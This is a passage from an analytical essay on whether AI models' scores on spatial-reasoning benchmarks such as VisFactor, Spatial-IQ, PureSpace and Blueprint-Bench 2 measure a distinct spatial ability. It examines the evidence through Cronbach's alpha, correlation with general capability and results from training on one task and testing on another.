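Better-looking reasoning doesn't guarantee better spatial ability. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on the reference explanations cut its shortcut rate from 26% to 19% and raised its accuracy on SpatialChain. But its scores on two other spatial benchmarks fell, from 45.3% to 38.0% on ERQA and from 79.1% to 75.7% on EmbSpatial-Bench. After training, every answer opened with "Looking at", which suggests the model had at least partly learned the style of those explanations.

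Generated puzzles allow a stricter check than photographs do, because the program that makes the puzzle records the correct state after every step. For the 8-centimetre sheet, a model could list the holes after opening the top half and again after opening the left half, and a script could compare each list with the stored positions without a judge. This would reveal when a model chose the right letter after a wrong unfolding. Even a correct list might have had no effect on the answer. To test that, researchers could change one of the positions in the model's written steps and see whether its final choice changes to match, much as Viveiros and colleagues swapped out hidden tokens.

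## Whether puzzle scores predict other spatial abilities

A model that undoes every fold correctly, with matching written steps, has shown that it can solve paper-folding puzzles. People who quote the score usually want it to show broader spatial ability, such as that the model could also plan how to load a van. Evidence that scores on different tests of the same ability agree, and that scores predict success on tasks outside the tests, would support that broader claim.

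Strong models tend to do well on most tests, so a paper-folding score will probably correlate with both a form board score and a history exam score. A correlation between two spatial tests supports a claim about spatial ability only if spatial tests correlate more strongly with each other than with non-spatial tests.

### What Cronbach's alpha measures

Yuan and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 for VisFactor's 20 tests. Alpha measures how consistently a set of tests separates strong test-takers from weak ones, by comparing the spread of their total scores with the spread that unrelated tests would produce. Totals spread out when the same models do well on every test. If the tests were unrelated, a model's high scores on some would cancel its low scores on others, and most models would have similar totals.

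If every test has the same spread of scores, alpha depends only on the number of tests, k, and the average correlation between pairs of tests, r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation between tests in VisFactor is about 0.5. Twenty tests with that average have an alpha of 10/10.5 = 0.95, close to the reported figure. Alpha would be 0.83 with five such tests and 0.99 with a hundred, so a high alpha partly reflects the number of tests.

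The formula for alpha does not depend on what the tests measure. Only seven of the 20 tests are in VisFactor's spatial group, and the others cover abilities such as memory, logic and recognizing half-erased words. If a single general capability drove every score, with a loading of 0.7 on each test, every pair of tests would correlate at 0.49 and alpha would be 0.95, even though the models had no distinct spatial ability.

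Something like this is likely in VisFactor because its test-takers differ so much in strength. The models' scores range from 2.4%, for a small Llama model from 2024, to 55.9%. Yuan and colleagues also included the students' average, 78.8%, as a 40th test-taker. It is 4.5 standard deviations above the average model and accounts for about a third of the spread in total scores. Including it probably raises alpha, because the students beat the models on most tests.

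Yuan and colleagues attribute the correlations to a shared general capability, but they argue that the ten factors are also real. Tests of the same factor correlate at 0.70 on average, and tests of different factors at 0.49. To remove the effect of general capability, they subtracted each model's average from its scores. The correlation between tests of different factors then fell to −0.06, while the correlation between tests of the same factor stayed positive, at 0.23.

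The −0.06 correlation means little, because subtracting the average from 20 scores pushes the typical correlation to about −1/19, or −0.05, whatever the tests measure. The 0.23 is better evidence that tests of the same factor share something extra, but it comes from only 14 pairs of tests, and the shared element may be a format. In all three tests of "closure speed", the model has to name something partly hidden. Two of the three visual memory tests pair each statement with its opposite, so a model that contradicts itself fails both, however good its memory is.

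Visualization is the most coherent factor. Its three tests, which are the form board, paper folding and folding flat patterns into solids, have an average correlation of 0.77. The least correlated pair, the form board and the flat patterns, correlates at 0.74, but 39 of the 190 pairs in the battery correlate more closely, and at least 26 of those are pairs of tests from different factors.

### Agreement with other benchmarks

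Yuan and colleagues also compared VisFactor with 13 existing benchmarks. These are some of the correlations between models' overall scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with VisFactor |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | Visual puzzles | 0.93 |
| MMMU-Pro | College subjects, with images | 0.81 |
| VisualSphinx | Visual logic puzzles | 0.23 |
| GamiBench | Origami | 0.22 |
| OCRBench v2 | Reading text in images | 0.02 |
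| MathVista | Mathematics with pictures | −0.49 |

Yuan and colleagues treat high correlations between VisFactor and other benchmarks as evidence that it measures visual intelligence, and low ones as evidence that it measures something the others miss. Psychologists look for both, but they need to predict in advance which tests should correlate. An origami benchmark should correlate highly with VisFactor, which includes paper folding. Yuan and colleagues counted the low correlation as a sign of VisFactor's unique contribution, but it could equally mean that one of the two isn't measuring spatial ability. The high correlation with MMMU-Pro, which covers college subjects, is also consistent with VisFactor largely measuring general capability.

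The correlation of −0.49 would mean that models with better visual skills tend to be worse at mathematics with pictures. This is hard to believe of models in general, and probably arises because few models have scores on both tests, a problem that Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. If two benchmarks had eight models in common, a measured correlation of 0.81 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.24 to 0.96, and one of 0.22 with anything from −0.57 to 0.80.

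Small samples matter even more in the breakdown by factor. Ten factors and 13 benchmarks give 130 correlations, and some will be large by chance. For example, the identical-pictures test correlates at 0.81 with the origami benchmark and at 0.93 with the text-reading benchmark, though those two benchmarks have little in common.

### Factors in people and in models

Psychologists found the factors behind VisFactor by comparing people, but models differ from one another for other reasons. One company may train its model on thousands of generated folding puzzles, which could raise its score on folding tests and no others. Another may have its model process images at a higher resolution, which would help on every test with fine detail. The tests could therefore group quite differently for models, even if every score were accurate.

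*Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely performance on two similar tasks is related in people and in models. Each picture shows identical boxes or cans, stacked up to four high on a four-by-four grid, and the solver counts them, including hidden ones. A hidden object counts only if it holds up something visible, so each picture has one right answer. If seven boxes are visible and two of them are on the second layer with nothing visible underneath, two more must be supporting them, and the answer is nine. Nine simpler questions test parts of the task, such as counting the columns or the visible objects.

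People counted correctly in 82.1% of the pictures. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, did so in 17.7%, and GPT-5.4 in 8.3%. The instructions required an answer in as few words as possible, which may have lowered the scores of models that work best by writing out their reasoning.

In two mental rotation tasks, the solver sees a stack of objects from two sides and counts those visible in the second view but not in the first. The views differ by 90 degrees in one task and 180 in the other. After controlling for scene difficulty, Rim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between people's success on the two tasks. The correlation was between 0.17 and 0.23 in most of the leading models and 0.07 in Kimi K2.5.

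Success on one kind of rotation predicts success on the other less well in a model than in a person. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.39 means that a person who gets the 90-degree question right has a 67% chance of getting the 180-degree one right, compared with 28% for a person who gets the 90-degree question wrong. For a model as accurate as Claude Opus 4.6 with a correlation of 0.2, the chances would be 48% and 29%.

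This needn't mean that people have a rotation ability that models lack. The human answers came from a team of annotators, and if some were better at rotation, that alone would link the two tasks. A single model has no such differences between annotators. Lucky guesses also weaken a correlation, and models may have made more of them. People got only about 46% right when they had to give a number, but about 97% when they chose among pictures, so much of the difficulty lay in counting. The human correlation of 0.39 may therefore partly reflect careful counting rather than rotation ability.

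The rankings are clearer evidence that models' skills are separate. Qwen3.5-27B came first of eight models at counting and seventh at rotation, with 15.9% on the 90-degree task. Claude Opus 4.6 came first at rotation, with 40.1%, and third at counting. Both tasks use the same stacks of boxes, but which of these two models appears to have better "spatial ability" depends on the task.

### What training on one task does for another

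Training gives a more direct test than correlation. If two tasks draw on the same ability, practice at one should help with the other.

Rim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-32B to give only the total number of objects. Its score on the total rose from 2.9% to 40.1%, but it never answered the question about hidden objects correctly, and it repeated the total on 88% of the simpler questions. Training may have taught it to give the total whatever the question, so these failures are weak evidence about what it could work out. A version trained on worked solutions that listed the parts before the total reached 46.7% and also improved on the parts.

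Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PureSpace*, trained networks on one puzzle and tested them on others. Each item shows a stepped solid and four options. The solver has to find the same solid after a rotation, its view from above ("projection"), or the piece that would complete it to a cube. The networks were small image models, not language models. They turned each picture into a list of numbers and chose the option whose list was closest to that of the question picture. This table averages the easy and hard questions, and guessing scores 25%:

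| Trained on | Rotation | Projection | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 90.8% | 27.6% | 24.8% |
| Projection | 23.5% | 99.8% | 68.7% |
| Completion | 26.0% | 21.8% | 99.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that each network overfitted to its own task and fell to chance on the others, although the network trained on projection did much better than chance on completion. The experiment shows that a network can score 90% on a rotation puzzle without learning anything useful for two closely related ones, so a high score on one puzzle doesn't imply a general ability.

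The networks may still have learned something about three-dimensional shape despite this result. Their input was only the pictures, without the question, so it didn't indicate that the task had changed. A network trained to pick out the same solid would still do so when the right answer was the missing piece.

In the same study, Li and colleagues improved results on all three tasks by training another network to read the solid's layers and corners from the picture, then having a program draw the view that the question called for. When GPT-4o could compare those drawings with the options, its score rose from 36.3% to 97.4% on easy questions and from 44.5% to 87.6% on hard ones. All three puzzles evidently depend on reading the shape accurately, so a model that learned to do this might improve on all of them. The program did the rotating, so the result doesn't show whether the models could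 have done it themselves.

More surprisingly, training on protein structures has also raised a model's score on spatial puzzles. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 12,000 questions about the structures of 1,000 proteins, such as whether two parts of the chain touch. They also trained it to support a reconstruction of each protein's shape. Its score on SpatialViz-Bench, which includes no proteins, rose from 26.6% to 32.7%.

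Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model went from solving almost none of the questions without guessing to solving perhaps a tenth of them. The gain doesn't seem to come only from practice with the question format, because training on the same format with shuffled answers lowered the score by about 1 point, and training the model to copy answer codes raised it by 2.

It is much less clear whether the model learned something spatial. Its largest gain, 6.8 points, was on a hard set of questions about graphs (networks of points and links), and it also improved on chemistry and general reasoning. Training on the shape reconstruction without the questions added less than 1 point on SpatialViz-Bench, while training on the questions without the reconstruction added 5 points. In a simplified version of the experiment, Gemma-4-12B did not improve overall across the ten benchmarks. Liu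 and colleagues leave open whether the training produced reusable reasoning, made existing abilities more reliable, or only changed how the model handles answer formats.

### Floor plans and everyday scenes

In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. It does this for 50 apartments in turn and can keep notes between them. The task is closer to practical work than paper folding is, since an estate agent might want the floor plans.

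Half of the score is the number of room connections that appear in both the model's plan and the real plan, divided by the number that appear in either. If the apartment has five connections and the model draws five, three of them correct, the result is 3/7, or 0.43. The other half covers things such as the number of rooms and the number of doors in each. Andon Labs then rescales the total so that random plans score 0 and perfect ones score 1.

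Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people. The comparison is inexact because people drew only 12 of the 50 apartments, which may have been easier or harder than the rest. The top score has risen quickly. GPT-5.5, one of the leading models when the test came out in May 2026, scored 0.362.

The scoring also gives little or no weight to the shapes and sizes of the rooms, and a mirror image of the apartment scores the same as the correct plan. Shepard and Metzler's test, by contrast, required people to tell an object from its mirror image. A model could match people on Blueprint-Bench 2 and still be unable to work out whether a sofa would fit through the hall.

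Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a benchmark of 522 open-ended questions about images and video clips, including questions about what fits. One is whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf. They would, but three leading models answered "no" on all three attempts. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% overall, compared with 93.1% for people. On the questions about physical and spatial logic, the figures were 53.6% and 94.9%.

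GPT-6 Astra scored 0.497 on Blueprint-Bench 2, not far below the human score of 0.586, but it is far behind people on the HSS questions. This is partly because people find those questions easy but are far from perfect at floor plans.

The two leaderboards can also show whether spatial tasks go together, because they have many models in common. For eleven of these models, a rank correlation compares their order on Blueprint-Bench 2 with their order on each part of HSS, where 1 means the same order:

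| Part of HSS | What the questions are about | Rank correlation with Blueprint-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | What happened before, or will happen next | 0.91 |
| Context | Patterns and rules that a scene implies | 0.89 |
| Space | What fits, what is in reach, what someone else can see | 0.81 |
| Mind | People's intentions and attention | 0.77 |

With eleven models, the differences between these figures could easily be due to chance. But if drawing floor plans and answering the spatial questions both drew on a distinct ability, the "Space" row should stand out. Instead, a model's rank on questions about events or people predicts its rank at drawing floor plans about as well as its rank on questions about space does. The simplest explanation is that all of these scores reflect general capability.

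There is less to go on for the puzzles themselves, because few models have taken both kinds of test:

| Model | VisFactor | Blueprint-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.9% | 0.362 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 0.265 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.7% | 0.067 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the last two models, but four models ranked at random would match at least this closely one time in six. Gemini 3 Flash's results are a reason not to rely on puzzle scores, because it solved 40.5% of VisFactor, well above most models, yet its floor plans were no better than random.

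### Robots and engineering tasks

The tasks in *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) are closer to engineering. Models have to pack boxes, fit pipes into a loop, build a dome from Lego bricks or reshape terrain so that rain collects in the right place. A program or simulator checks each answer.

The three models that Vira and Harris tested have VisFactor scores too, and the overall results are broadly consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest on both, with 34.9% on the engineering tasks, where Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each scored 57.6%. Results on individual tasks are less consistent. On VisFactor's form board, Claude scored 2.1% and GPT-5.2 scored 27.1%, but on packing boxes, probably the most similar engineering task, Claude scored 68.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 33.3%. There were only nine packing problems, so the reversal may be partly luck.

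Rim and colleagues gave the Spatial-IQ puzzles to five vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions and output a robot's movements. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with their published success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

With five models and no ties, a correlation of 0.80 means the two rankings differ by two swaps of neighbouring models. Random rankings would agree at least that well about 7% of the time. Rim and colleagues describe the result as preliminary and not statistically significant. One of VisFactor's 13 comparison benchmarks tests models that control agents in simulated environments, but Yuan and colleagues don't discuss how it relates to their puzzles.

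Even a firm correlation of 0.80 wouldn't show that spatial ability was responsible. Suppose that a study of many models found this correlation between puzzle scores and robot success, and that both also correlated at 0.9 with a test of general capability that had nothing to do with space. The correlation left after allowing for general capability is

(0.80 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = −0.05

In that case, the puzzles would add nothing to what the general test already predicted. To show otherwise, researchers would need to compare models of similar general strength, or train one copy of a model on puzzles and another on an unrelated task of similar difficulty. If the copy trained on puzzles then controlled a robot better, that would be much stronger evidence than any correlation reported so far.
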